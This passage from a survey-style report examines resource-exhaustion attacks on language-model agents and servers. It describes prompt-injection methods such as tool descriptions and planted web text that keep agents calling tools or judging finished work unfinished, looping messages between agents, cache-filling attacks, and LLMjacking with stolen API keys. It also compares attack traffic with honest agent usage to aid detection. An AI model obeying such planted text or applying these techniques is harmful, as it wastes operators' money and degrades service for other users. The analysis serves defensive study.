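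The geometric mean of the factors across five business benchmarks was 10.3, ranging by model from 4.1 for Sonnet 5 to 19.3 for Qwen. These averages probably overstate the typical effect, because three of the five benchmarks use the highest number of calls recorded under attack rather than the median. The perfect completion rate is partly a result of selection, since Yu and colleagues looked for attacks that left the original task intact.

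The attack was less effective when the attacker had less access. In a separate test on customer-support tasks, Yu and colleagues left the user's request unchanged and relied only on the tool's description to get the agent to start checking. The median number of calls rose 1.6-fold to 3.6-fold, depending on the model. Agents used the tool in 16 of 29 runs and completed the original task in 22.

Yu and colleagues also measured tokens in a comparison of several attacks with a limit of 40 turns. OverServe increased tool calls by 7 to 10 times and total input and output tokens by a median of 8.7 times. The increase in tokens is much less than the square of the increase in calls, probably because status messages are short and the starting context makes up most of the input at each step.

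Counting the longest context only once, as if rereading it were free, lowered the median increase to 1.62 times. Neither figure measures actual charges, but the extra cost would probably be closer to the lower figure with a discount as large as Anthropic's and a cache that lasts for the whole run.

### Content that makes finished work look unfinished

In LoopTrap, the attacker places text in a web page, document or other source that the agent will read, and that text leads the model to judge a finished task incomplete. Xu and colleagues call this "termination poisoning". It doesn't require a malicious tool or a dishonest customer. The attacker needs to know what kind of task the agent is doing, but can't see the agent's instructions, its model's parameters or the run in progress.

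They first tried ten kinds of fixed text on 60 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, file handling and other tools. They ran each combination of text and task five times on each of eight models. On average, agents took 2.33 times as many steps as normal, ranging from 1.31 times for GLM-5 to 3.5 times for GPT-4o-mini.

Tasks were generally harder to prolong when the agent could check its answer. One kind of text multiplied the number of steps by 3.6 on technology questions but by only 1.7 on maths problems. An agent can verify a calculation, but it has no clear way to tell when it has done enough research on a historical question.

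Xu and colleagues then had a language model adapt the text to each agent and task. This raised the averages to 3.57 times the normal number of steps and 3.93 times the normal number of tokens, with a maximum of 25 times the steps. In one geography task, the agent normally took six steps. It took seven with generic text and 24 with text about the subject of the question, which led it to search one website after another for data it didn't need, though it gave the same answer each time.

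A model's resistance to fixed texts did not reliably predict its resistance to adapted ones. Gemini 3 Pro took 1.74 times as many steps with the fixed texts but 4.31 times as many with the adapted ones, the largest average of any model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the smallest average with the adapted texts, at 2.49.

The reported success rate of 86.3% is the share of agent and task combinations for which at least one attempt succeeded, not the chance that a single planted passage would work. An attempt counted as a success if the agent took at least twice as many steps as normal, and the attacker had up to 20 rounds of up to three attempts each to find a text that worked.

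After a failed attempt, LoopTrap also examined the agent's reasoning and actions before revising the text, and this information would be hard to get about someone else's agent. An attacker would need a similar agent to practise on, and would have to predict the user's question closely enough to write about it. An attacker who can only plant a general passage may get results closer to the 2.33-fold average for fixed text. All of these experiments used simulated tools, so they don't measure how often an agent would find the passage on the real web.

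Yu and colleagues compared OverServe with their own hand-written version of LoopTrap, which may have been weaker than the adaptive one. Their LoopTrap increased tool calls by 2 to 10 times whether or not background updates were continuing. OverServe added few calls once the updates had finished, so a company that tests a tool without background updates is less likely to see the problem.

### Loops between agents

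When agents can send each other messages, one agent's output can start another agent's run. *Mobius Injection* (Liang, 2026) describes a message with no stopping condition that changes as it passes from agent to agent and makes each one do more work. The attacker only needs to get the message to one agent that communicates with others. Liang argues that because longer inputs take more computation, a message that grows more complex at each hop could exhaust resources across the whole network. *CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a related attack that spreads between agents and stops them from working.

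*From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) describes two agents that keep delegating the same work to each other because a website the attacker controls contains a false rule about which agent has to verify a result. Each delegation looks normal by itself, but the loop uses up the run's step limit and ends in an error. The user pays for the tokens and gets no result, unlike in attacks that let the agent finish its task. The experiment started with the malicious content already in place, so it doesn't show how easily an attacker could get it there.

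A limit on each agent's steps may not stop such a loop. If k agents each run once, for up to n turns with a cap of M output tokens per turn, they produce at most k·n·M tokens in total. But if every new message starts a new run with a new allowance of turns, that bound no longer applies, and the agents can continue for as long as they keep sending messages.

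## When one user's long requests slow down everyone else

Every extra token adds to someone's costs but delays other users only if their requests need the same hardware at the same time. A chatbot operator can pay thousands of dollars for long answers while its customers still get quick replies, because the model provider has spare hardware. If a company runs a model on one server rented by the month, the same requests add almost nothing to its bill but can leave customers waiting for minutes.

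### Continuous batching

Early systems ran requests in fixed batches and started the next batch only when every answer in the current one was complete. If 15 answers were 500 tokens long and the sixteenth was 32,000, 15 of the 16 slots would sit idle for more than 98% of the batch's running time.

Continuous batching removes that wait. After each decoding step, the server replaces finished requests with waiting ones. Many servers also split long prompts into chunks and process them between decoding steps, so one long prefill doesn't stall everyone else.

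The average number of occupied places is the rate at which requests arrive multiplied by how long each one runs. Suppose a server has 16 places and receives one honest request per second, each lasting five seconds. Honest users then occupy five places. If an attacker sends an 80-second request every ten seconds, those requests occupy eight more. With 13 places in use on average, a new request rarely waits long, although the attacker uses more of the server than everyone else combined. If the attacker sends one every five seconds, the hostile requests alone would fill all 16 places, and the queue grows for as long as the attack lasts.

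Wang and colleagues derive a similar condition. On a server with B places and enough memory, they expect users to be isolated from one another while utilisation stays below 1 − 1/B, or about 94% with 16 places. Each hostile request then delays others by roughly 1/B of the time the server needs to read its prompt, however long the answer. With 16 places and a prompt that takes 100 milliseconds to read, the delay is about six milliseconds.

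This fits the measured delays of 3% to 5.7% when at least half the requests were hostile. The test server had 16 places and ran Qwen3 8B on a 48-gigabyte card using vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models. Each token after the first took about 7% longer.

### When the KV cache fills up

A server with free places still can't accept a new request if it has no memory left for it. Each running request has a KV cache that grows and normally stays in memory until the request ends. Suppose the 16-place server has room for 100,000 cached tokens. Sixteen ordinary requests of 1,000 tokens each fill 16% of that memory. Six attack requests that have reached 16,000 tokens each, plus four ordinary ones, fill all of it while six places are still empty.

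New requests then have to wait. By default, vLLM admits them in order of arrival and stops at the first one that doesn't fit, even if a smaller request behind it would. Running requests also need more memory for every token they generate, so the server has to evict some of them. It starts with the one it admitted most recently, which favours long requests that have been running for a while over legitimate ones that have just started.

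In current versions of vLLM, the server discards an evicted request's cache and puts the request at the front of the queue. When memory becomes available, the server reruns prefill on the prompt and all the text the model had already generated. A small increase in memory use can therefore force the server to repeat a lot of work, and if memory stays nearly full, it may evict the same request again.

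Wang and colleagues' attack, Fill and Squeeze, keeps the cache close to its limit. They compared it with three attacks that only try to make outputs long. The table shows honest users' average wait for their first token, in seconds. The Fill and Squeeze results are for the version that consists of ordinary text.

| Model | No attack | Engorgio | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack | Fill and Squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
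| Qwen3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.80 | 0.85 | 11.05 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 3.46 | 10.55 | 97.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.07 | 13.29 | 5.31 |

The abstract of the October 2026 version gives a slowdown of 75 to 742 times, based on the first two models. The slowdown on the third was about 68 times. The paper's introduction still has an older range of 20 to 280 times, which Gu and colleagues repeat in their survey. These ratios are large partly because a lightly loaded server responds in about a tenth of a second, but the absolute delays are also serious. On Qwen3, the 99th percentile of waiting times was 400 seconds. Answers that had already started also slowed down, with the average time per token rising from 35 to 194 milliseconds.

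The table also weakens the paper's claim that earlier attacks are largely ineffective. Engorgio caused no evictions and almost no delay, but LoopLLM made Qwen3 users wait 12 times as long as normal and caused more evictions than Fill and Squeeze did. ExtendAttack delayed users of the DeepSeek model more than twice as long as Fill and Squeeze did. An attacker can evidently fill the cache unintentionally by sending enough requests with long outputs. Continuous batching protected honest users in the earlier experiment because the server still had memory available.

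An attack's effect also depends on the serving software. SGLang, another open-source serving program, reserves cache space for up to 4,096 future tokens when it admits a request, so it can run out of available space before the cache is physically full. Engorgio had no effect on Gemma under vLLM, but under SGLang it raised the average wait to 201 seconds. LoopLLM raised it to 267 seconds, longer than Fill and Squeeze's 212.

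### ThinkTrap's server measurements

ThinkTrap's results look much worse for the defender. Li and colleagues report that sending five attack prompts per minute to a server with 16 Huawei Ascend processors could cut throughput to 1% of normal and make response times up to 100 times as long. In a February 2026 conference talk, they gave the same figures for five to ten prompts per minute, which is well within the request limits of many services.

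The 1% figure is hard to interpret because the paper defines throughput only as output tokens per second. If that means the speed of each request, a server that divides its capacity evenly among 100 requests would run each at 1% of full speed without producing fewer tokens overall. If it means the total output of the server, the attack wasted almost all of the server's capacity.

Another test ran an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on four RTX 2080 Ti cards, consumer hardware from 2018, using the general-purpose Transformers library instead of a dedicated serving program. The attack sent ten prompts a minute, with output capped at 32,768 tokens. Each prompt initially added about four minutes of computation, so the server received about 40 minutes of new work every minute. After about 80 prompts, it ran out of memory and many requests failed or timed out.

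Li and colleagues conclude that output caps are a poor defence, but their result is weak evidence against caps on better hardware. Their server still slowed down significantly with a cap of 256 tokens and remained stable only at 128. Ten answers a minute at 256 tokens each come to 43 tokens per second for the entire server, while the card in Wang and colleagues' tests generated about 29 tokens per second for each running request when it was not under attack. Ten honest customers a minute asking for 200-word answers might well have slowed Li's older server too.

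In a third test, Li and colleagues ran a 70-billion-parameter model with dedicated serving software on eight Ascend processors, each with 64 gigabytes of memory. Ten attack prompts a minute still brought the service down, so old hardware isn't the only reason these attacks work. A scheduler that made long requests take turns prevented the outage when there was only one attacker.

### ReasoningBomb's traffic simulation

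Liu and colleagues modelled a server to measure how much of its computing time hostile requests take up. The server's eight A100 graphics processors all work on one request at a time, in order of arrival. The researchers used 100 short factual questions from SimpleQA as honest traffic, then replaced up to 10% of them with ReasoningBomb prompts. With a cap of 32,000 tokens, the hostile 10% took 64.3% of the computing time.

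That share implies how much more a hostile request costs than an honest one. If a fraction h of requests is hostile and each takes r times as long as an honest request, their share of computing time is

s = h · r ÷ (h · r + 1 − h)

which gives r = s(1 − h) ÷ (h(1 − s)). For h = 0.1 and s = 0.643, r is about 16. The table applies the same calculation to the other caps.

| Output cap | Hostile share of computing time | Implied cost of a hostile request | Honest requests completed per minute |
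|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 27.4% | 3.4 times | 9.65 → 6.90 |
| 8,000 | 43.0% | 6.8 times | 8.69 → 5.73 |
| 16,000 | 57.2% | 12 times | 7.89 → 4.36 |
| 32,000 | 64.3% | 16 times | 8.52 → 4.28 |

The main ReasoningBomb experiment also found a factor of 16 between the length of the attack's responses and those for SimpleQA. The simulation essentially converts that ratio into a share of computing time, so its result depends heavily on what honest users ask. If they had sent AIME problems, for which the attack's responses are only 1.6 times as long, the hostile 10% would have taken about 15% of the computing time.

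The throughput figures imply a smaller factor, with a hostile request taking about nine times as much computing time as an honest one. When a server handles one request at a time, honest throughput should fall by the same percentage as the attacker's share of computing time, but at the highest cap it fell by half instead of 64%. Chance may explain the difference, since the simulation used only 100 questions and ten attack prompts. If those prompts happened to replace a few unusually slow questions, the remaining honest traffic would be faster. The small sample makes the results for lower attack rates even less certain. At 1% hostile traffic, the reported 20.7% share of computing time implies a factor of 26, presumably based on a single hostile request.

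### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how many requests the server can run at once. Liu and colleagues' simulated server runs one at a time, so every long request delays everyone behind it. Wang and colleagues' can run 16. A provider that batches requests still has to do the attacker's work, but its other users don't have to wait for that work to finish. Liu and colleagues' simulation is therefore better evidence of how much capacity an attack consumes than of how long users would wait in practice.

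Memory matters just as much. When Wang and colleagues spread the model over more cards without strengthening the attack, the delay was much shorter with four cards than with two, and eight cards eliminated the threat. In tests based on real traffic records, the attack cost up to 40% less at busy times because other users had already filled part of the cache.

A production server is harder to attack this way when it has more free memory, but there is little public data on how much memory these servers keep free. Wang and colleagues recorded cache use in one production deployment of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, without attacking it. At the highest of three load levels, cache use peaked at 63%. Even at that peak, an attacker would have had to fill the remaining 37%. A provider that runs its servers closer to capacity to save money would have less spare memory to absorb an attack.

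Token caps limit how much memory and time a single request can take. Fill and Squeeze had almost no effect on Llama 3.1, which ran with a limit of 8,192 tokens for the prompt and answer combined and also tended to stop early. Honest users waited 127 milliseconds for their first token during the attack and 144 without it. In the ReasoningBomb simulation, lowering the cap from 32,000 tokens to 4,000 reduced the implied cost of a hostile request from 16 times that of an honest one to 3.4 times.

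To predict how long an attack will delay other users, an operator needs to know how much work the hostile requests add per minute and how much spare capacity the server has. The percentage of requests that are hostile is a poor guide by itself. In the mildest experiment on Wang and colleagues' server, three quarters of the requests were hostile, while the simulated server lost half its throughput for honest requests when only 10% were hostile.

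### From a slow model to a slow application

An application usually does more than run a model. It may also search a database, call outside services and check the answer before showing it. Gu and colleagues give a simple formula for how an attack on one stage affects the whole:

overall slowdown = 1 + f(A − 1)

Here f is the stage's normal share of the total time, and A is how many times slower the attack makes that stage. The formula assumes that the stages run one after another and that the attack affects only one of them. f is unrelated to the percentage of hostile requests.

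In Gu and colleagues' self-driving car example, an attack slowed a camera system's object tracking by an average of 453.8 times, but the whole system by only 28.4 times. Tracking's share of the normal running time, f, is therefore 27.4 ÷ 452.8, or about 6%. If the system had a deadline of twice its normal running time, an attack would have to slow tracking more than 17-fold to make the system miss it. A chatbot spends much more of its time running the model, so f is closer to one, and an attack that slows the model slows the whole system by almost as much.

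The formula doesn't cover queues, where a modest increase in work can make requests wait much longer. In the simplest queueing model, the average time a request spends in the system is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − load). Raising the load from 80% to 95% increases the work by less than a fifth but makes the average request take four times as long.

Gu and colleagues cite an experiment with the same effect, in which devices classified easy images themselves and sent uncertain ones to a shared cloud model. An attacker altered the images so that the devices sent almost all of them, which raised demand on the cloud by 2.16 times. The service was already close to capacity, and its honest users' 99th-percentile response time rose by 2.26 to 12.8 times, depending on the pattern in which requests arrived.

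### Autoscaling turns the delay back into a bill

Many cloud services add servers automatically when queues grow or response times rise. This protects users from the slowdown, but the operator pays for hardware to process the attacker's requests. In the ReasoningBomb simulation, a server under attack completed half as many legitimate requests per minute, so restoring the original rate would take two servers instead of one.

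Suppose each server rents for $20 an hour, so the second one adds $480 a day. The attacker sends about 1,360 requests a day, slightly less than one per minute, so each hostile request costs the operator around 35 cents, even if the operator pays no per-token charge. An operator whose original server had spare capacity would pay nothing extra until that capacity ran out, and would then have to rent a whole additional server.

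Adding servers also takes time, and users keep waiting while each new one loads the model. Wang and colleagues' test with eight cards suggests that more hardware can defeat an attack of fixed strength, but an attacker who can afford it may send more requests. Most operators therefore set a maximum number of servers. Once an attack pushes the service to that maximum, the queue grows again, although the bill stops rising.

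## Incidents and bills on record

Outside the laboratory, the best-documented large bills come from people stealing access to a model to use or sell it. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, a term the company Sysdig coined by analogy with cryptojacking, in which an intruder mines cryptocurrency on someone else's computers. Sysdig dates the first documented cases of LLMjacking to mid-2024.

Such theft can leave a victim with the same bill as a denial-of-wallet attack, but the thief aims to get the model's output rather than to cause the loss.

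### The Google and Mandiant investigations

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2 November 2026) is based on break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated that year. The victims were financial, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and Asia Pacific. According to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026), fraudulent charges in some cases exceeded $100,000 in a day, and the total at some companies reached $1 million before they cut off the intruder's access.

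At the illustrative prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, running up a $100,000 bill in one day takes about 7.4 million short requests, or 86 per second. If each answer is 32,000 tokens long, it takes only 125,000 requests, or about 1.4 per second.

The intruders most often got in with a stolen or exposed cloud credential, such as a service account key, which a program uses to identify itself. A group that Google tracks as UNC6993 used a misconfigured service account key to enter one company's cloud. It then tried to create more API keys and switch on more services, and "quickly" ran up over $100,000 in charges, according to a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. The article also mentions six-figure costs "in six minutes", but in the passage The Hacker News quotes from Google, costs of that size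 took a day.

*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports several incidents in which the intruder activated AI services that the victim had never used. Even a company that doesn't use language models can therefore receive a large bill for them. In these cases the activation can be the first sign of trouble, before any spending, and Google advises companies to treat any unauthorised activation of a model service as a critical security incident.

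### A bill of nearly a million dollars

The largest case in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) involved an intruder who supplied stolen API keys to Jet Night, an underground service that resells access to models. The victim incurred nearly $1 million in token costs from more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, an average of at least 17 per second.

The whole bill may not have come from those eight hours. Markovic presents the calls and the bill as parts of one attack, but Sugue reports them separately. Google's summary also describes $100,000 in a day as remarkable and the $1 million totals as cumulative, which would be odd if a company had lost almost $1 million in eight hours.

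The difference matters for working out what the thieves were doing. If the 500,000 calls account for the entire bill, they cost an average of almost $2 each, about 2.5 times as much as the 32,000-token answer in the earlier example. If they account for only $100,000, they cost an average of 20 cents each, about 15 times as much as a short request. A high average cost is weak evidence of a sponge attack, because a coding agent that sends a long transcript with every call could plausibly reach either average in normal work. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, an uncached request with 250,000 tokens of context costs $2 before any output.

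### The market for resold access

Google's investigators saw a division of labour between people who break into companies and people who sell what they steal. The sellers run gateways, which Google calls "LLM Mixers", that pool stolen keys, measure each customer's usage and hide where the requests come from. To the customer, the gateway looks much like an ordinary API.

Jet Night charged about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it described as the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, according to Markovic. Google concluded from the gap that the service could profit only by using stolen keys. At the illustrative prices, $60 pays for 75 long answers, so a seller who bought tokens at list price would quickly lose money on a heavy user.

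Resellers can also get cheap tokens without stolen keys. *Cheap AI Token Resellers* (Papp, 2026) summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard into sellers who charge about a tenth of the normal price. Some open new accounts in bulk to use up the free credits. Others run up a bill on a card that later fails, or pay in advance and then reverse the payment. Sellers also take tokens from consumer apps and badly built support chatbots. Each account may yield little, but automation makes the business profitable. The model provider usually bears the loss from account fraud, while an app's developer pays for tokens taken through the app.

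The victim can lose far more than the seller earns. A $1 million bill equals about 16,700 monthly payments of $60. Because Jet Night's customers paid a flat fee, they had no financial reason to use fewer tokens.

Sellers need a steady supply of new keys because owners revoke the old ones. Jet Night announced several outages on its Telegram channel, and Google says they probably happened because victims discovered the break-ins. In another case, an attacker registered a domain name similar to the name of one of a company's internal computers and used it to route the company's model access to a different resale service. That service's paying customers then used up the company's quotas, which could leave its own staff without access.

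*Resource Hijacking*, an entry in the Amazon Web Services (AWS) catalogue of attack techniques, describes the same business model. An intruder who controls an AWS cloud account can sell or trade access to the models on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from several companies. The account holder is responsible for the charges.

*LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google expects criminals to favour this kind of theft over cryptojacking. Google has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the threat because it sells cloud services and security consulting, but its argument doesn't depend on the forecast. The storefronts and their prices already show that stolen access has buyers.

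### How thieves find and test keys

Many working credentials have leaked. *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 526 of the 768 were root keys, which give unrestricted control of an account. The researchers found that 88% of all the leaked credentials they tested still worked. *Hackers Hijack AWS Account to Run Paid AI Models in LLMjacking Attack* (Ahmed, 2026) covers an incident that security researchers at FortiGuard Labs described in September 2026, in which an intruder used a leaked administrator key to subscribe the owner's AWS account to AI models and run up charges.

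For *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher hrbrmstr planted decoy AWS credentials on a network of computers set up to attract attackers. Over six days in late August and early September, someone stole 53 of them and tried each one on Bedrock within ten seconds of taking it. The credentials gave no access to a real account, so the experiment shows how quickly a thief can act but not how much a victim would lose.

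The thief tried the decoys on the cheapest model available, which fits other evidence about how thieves test keys. O RLY CYBER (2026), an account that posts security news, summarises research by the monitoring company Datadog on tools that limit their test responses to four tokens. Some of these tools also check the credits in the victim's account to estimate its value. Markovic mentions a group in Google's report whose test requests were too small to set off the victims' alerts.

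This caution makes sense for someone who wants to use or sell a working key. An attacker who only wanted to hurt the owner might also test the key first, but would have less reason to find out what a buyer would pay for the account.

### Open endpoints and hijacked chatbots

An attacker doesn't need an API key if a server accepts requests from anyone. In a campaign that the company Pillar Security named Operation Bizarre Bazaar, criminals searched for such servers and resold access to them. SecurityWeek reports that the campaign mainly affected companies running their own models, often on test systems or servers without authentication.

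Pillar's decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day, according to Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. These figures show that attackers were searching systematically, but not how many real servers they took over. Companies that run their own models receive no token bill, so they would notice an attack through slower service or a need for extra hardware.

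A public support chatbot is meant to be open to anyone, but some people use it for work its owner never intended to pay for. Google places outsiders' use of a chatbot to generate code at the low end of resource theft. Papp describes a larger version, in which resellers send their customers' requests through someone else's chatbot.

Programming requests to a support chatbot can increase its owner's costs even if each request is ordinary. At the illustrative prices, a programming request with a 3,000-token answer, which a programmer might consider a normal length, costs the owner 5.6 times as much as a support question with a 500-token answer. By the cost formula, this resembles a sponge attack sent through a company's application, except that the user wants the code.

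### What thieves do with the tokens

Some stolen access goes to people who are not paying customers. CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate*, which covers Sysdig's data from the first half of 2024, reports that requests had risen tenfold by July and that most of the prompts were for role-play. The senders presumably wanted conversation, and some may have wanted it without a record under their own names.

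Sysdig investigated a November 2025 intrusion in which the intruder found AWS credentials in publicly accessible storage, moved through 19 identities in the victim's account and ran models on Bedrock. The intruder also started GPU servers to train models, and used language models during the break-in to write malicious code and make decisions.

Google describes a similar case: an attacker set up public gateways to several companies' models and installed a hidden program that queried a model before running commands. John Hultquist, the Google group's chief analyst, told Sugue that agents and stolen tokens give attackers an advantage in scale. These attackers use the tokens to commit other crimes, so revoking the key interrupts those crimes as well as stopping the charges.

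One intruder in Google's report came closer to showing an interest in the victims' losses. According to TechRadar, this attacker signed victims up for pay-as-you-go plans and sent many requests to expensive models. The attacker repeatedly created and deleted short-lived service accounts to get around rate limits, and watched the cloud provider's billing page to see the financial impact.

Both a thief and an attacker who wanted to ruin a company would have reason to watch that page. The attacker could measure progress, while the thief could check how much credit was left to take and whether a sudden jump in the bill could alert the owner. The choice of expensive models also fits either motive, since resellers advertise those models. A thief who expects the owner to revoke the key soon also has reason to spend heavily. Theft is the more likely explanation, because Muncaster reports that Google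 attributed the incidents to "a diverse set" of financially motivated groups.

### Why deliberate attacks may be missing from the record

None of the incidents above is a confirmed sponge attack intended only to hurt the company that paid. The most direct explanation is that attackers can resell stolen access. If resellers charge a tenth of the normal price, $1 million of stolen usage could bring in about $100,000, which an attacker would give up by using the same key to generate pointless output.

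That explanation fits stolen keys and chatbots that an attacker can put to other uses, but it fits text planted in a web page or a tool description less well. The attacker in the OverThink experiments never receives the victim's extra reasoning tokens and so has nothing to resell. A competitor, an extortionist or someone with a grudge might still plant such text, but an attacker who only wants money can usually make more by stealing a key.

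Victims may also keep quiet. Dorsett and colleagues suggested this as a reason for the shortage of detailed reports on serverless computing, and it applies here too. Mandiant's cases come from companies that had a break-in serious enough to investigate, so they over-represent large, sudden losses. The operator in the earlier example, who lost $6,408 to a chatbot visitor, might pay the bill and lower the output cap without reporting the loss.

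Companies may already have recorded some attacks as overspending. A stolen key leaves clues that an administrator can recognise, such as an unfamiliar login, a new service account or a model that nobody at the company uses. But when planted text sends a company's own agent into a loop, the agent makes the calls with the company's key and the usual model, so the bill looks the same as if the agent had got stuck by accident.

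To tell the two apart, someone has to read the agent's transcript, if the company saved it, and find the text that kept the agent running. Few people would do that for a small overrun, especially since ordinary use can also produce surprising charges. Public incident reports therefore probably undercount planted-text attacks relative to theft, even if such attacks are rare.

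## What heavy legitimate use looks like

An operator needs to know what normal use looks like to tell an agent trapped by an attack from a busy one. In *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed two weeks of traffic from a large platform whose agents do coding, testing, data analysis and office work. Their sample contains 11.7 million requests in 948,400 sessions, where a session is a continuing conversation that may cover several tasks. They didn't label requests as honest or hostile, so the sample could include a few attacks.

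### Long inputs and short outputs

The median request in this sample had 70,026 input tokens and 188 output tokens. A tenth of requests had more than 229,000 input tokens. Inputs are this long because an agent resends its transcript at every step, even if the next step is a brief command. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a production session in which the model took in 166,721 tokens at the 261st step and produced 151.

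Coding agents show the same imbalance. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studied 760.5 million model calls that GitHub Copilot's coding agent made in one week of June 2026. The median call had 68,000 input tokens and 247 output tokens, not counting reasoning. An earlier study of text-only API traffic found a median prompt of 750 tokens, so an alarm set to catch unusually long prompts in that traffic would go off for most of a coding agent's calls.

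These inputs cost less than their length suggests. In the median request that Zheng and colleagues recorded, 98.1% of the input was already in the cache. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, a request matching all of these medians would cost about 3 cents, 50% more than a short chatbot answer. Without the cache, it would cost 57 cents.

If a developer pauses long enough for cached text to expire, the next request can cost 18 times as much, even if nothing else about it changes. Chang and colleagues studied a coding agent whose provider kept cached text for five minutes, and 59.4% of its sessions lost cached text at least once.

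### Long runs and repeated calls

The median session on the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied had two requests, but 5% of sessions had at least 76 and 1% had at least 250. The largest 5% accounted for 56.1% of all requests. They averaged about 138 requests each, compared with fewer than six for the other sessions.

Much of this volume comes from agents continuing their own work. In the Copilot traffic, the agent initiated 87% of model calls and made an average of 6.6 calls per user message.

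Long runs often come from failures. When a build or command fails, the agent reads the error, changes something and tries again. Liu and colleagues found such retry loops in about 9% of Copilot's turns, or about 8.7 million of the 95.1 million turns sampled in a week. A turn is one user message and everything the agent does in response. Turns with retry loops had a median of 36 model calls, each with more than 80,000 input tokens. Failed builds also returned seven to eight times as much text as successful ones.

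*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about eight months of records from 43 developers using Claude Code and Codex for their own work. When the context grew between steps, the average increase was 1,700 to 1,800 tokens. This steady growth makes an honest run's total input rise roughly with the square of the number of steps, as in an attack. At API prices, the median session cost $0.61, but 1% of sessions cost $178 or more, at least 292 times the median. The developers were building and testing research systems, so their heaviest sessions may cost more than those of most programmers.

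Agents doing legitimate work also check repeatedly whether something has finished, and OverServe exploits this behaviour. In TraceLab, 24% of the Codex tool calls with usable timings went to a tool that mostly waits for a running command or interrupts it. These calls produced a cluster of very short responses, about 40 tokens each. An agent waiting for a slow test suite could leave much the same record as one waiting for a background operation that an attacker keeps from finishing.

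Repeated searches are common too. Chang and colleagues studied a production search agent in which 27% of distinct queries occurred more than once, and these queries made up 67.3% of all search calls. Many of the repeats came from different sessions, so these figures are weaker evidence about repetition within a single run.

### Timing and bursts

Activity at night can be legitimate even on a service whose users work in offices, because software can start tasks without them. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, weekday requests fell at night to 17.6% of their daytime level, but automated triggers started 35.8% of tasks, and these tasks arrived more evenly throughout the day. On a service with customers in many time zones, the overall daily pattern can disappear. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found no pronounced daily pattern in the volume of 1.48 billion requests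 to a global marketplace for models.

Regular timing is also normal for automated work. When Zheng and colleagues grouped recurring tasks and weighted each group by its number of tasks, the median interval between repeats was 5.5 minutes, or about 260 runs a day. The slow "leech" programs that Kelly and colleagues imagined for serverless computing would look much the same.

Automation isn't a reliable sign of heavy use. The median request had 27,400 input tokens in automated tasks and 52,000 in tasks that a person started. Among the largest 5% of sessions, those in which people started every task accounted for 80.1% of requests.

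Legitimate users also commonly send requests faster than a person could type them. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, studied 6.12 billion requests to a platform that hosts thousands of models. About half of a user's repeat requests to the same model came within a tenth of a second of the previous one. Traffic also arrives in bursts. In the FineServe data, the busiest 5% of seconds in an hour carried about 9.5% to 18% of that hour's requests, depending on the type of model and the hour.

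Nixon and colleagues also found that many users of one popular model became active at about the same time. They suggest these may be related accounts or coordinated applications, perhaps spreading their traffic to stay under the platform's limits. A reseller's gateway or an attacker who opened accounts in bulk could produce the same pattern. A year of records with user identifiers, timings and token counts was not enough to tell which explanation was right.

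### Very long outputs

Output length is a more promising signal for agents because they usually write little at each step. In TraceLab, only 1% of responses exceeded 6,571 tokens in Claude Code or 3,508 in Codex, including reasoning. Some longer outputs are still routine. When a transcript nears the model's context limit, many agents ask the model to summarise it and continue from the summary. In the coding agent that Chang and colleagues studied, summarising took an average of 5,000 output tokens, about 27 times the median output on Zheng's platform.

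Long outputs are much more common on reasoning models. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied billions of requests to Alibaba's cloud service and found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning could be four times as long as its answers on average. Hard maths problems like those from AIME draw long responses without any attack, and a customer who asks for a detailed report has good reason to want thousands of tokens.

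Xiang and colleagues found that output lengths from most of the non-reasoning models closely followed an exponential distribution. A constant stopping probability would produce this pattern, as in the earlier formula for expected length. If answers to legitimate requests average 500 tokens and follow this distribution, about one in 22,000 is longer than 5,000 tokens. An operator could then set an alarm at that length and rarely disturb a legitimate customer.

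Agents' output lengths don't fit an exponential distribution nearly as well. The median response in Claude Code was 252 tokens. With that median, an exponential distribution predicts that 1% of responses would exceed about 1,670 tokens, but the actual figure is four times as high. An operator who set an alarm from the typical length alone would flag far more honest responses than expected. Reasoning outputs also fit the distribution less well, so the operator of a reasoning service would need to measure the longest honest responses directly.

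### Attacks compared with honest coding runs

The table compares results from the agent attacks described earlier with heavy legitimate use by coding agents. The figures for legitimate use come from Zhu and colleagues, except for output per run, which comes from the Copilot data that Liu and colleagues analysed.

| Attack | Measurement | Under attack | Honest 90th percentile | Honest 99th percentile |
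|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoopTrap, geography task | Steps per run | 24 | 20 | 86 |
| OverServe, limit of 40 turns | Tool calls per run | 40 | 30 | 113 |
| OverServe, limit of 200 steps | Tool calls per run | 200 | 30 | 113 |
| OverThink, planted skill file in Claude Code | Output tokens per run, without reasoning | 10,545 | 9,200 | – |
| *Beyond Max Tokens*, Mistral Large | Output tokens per response | About 9,500 | 1,671 | 6,571 |

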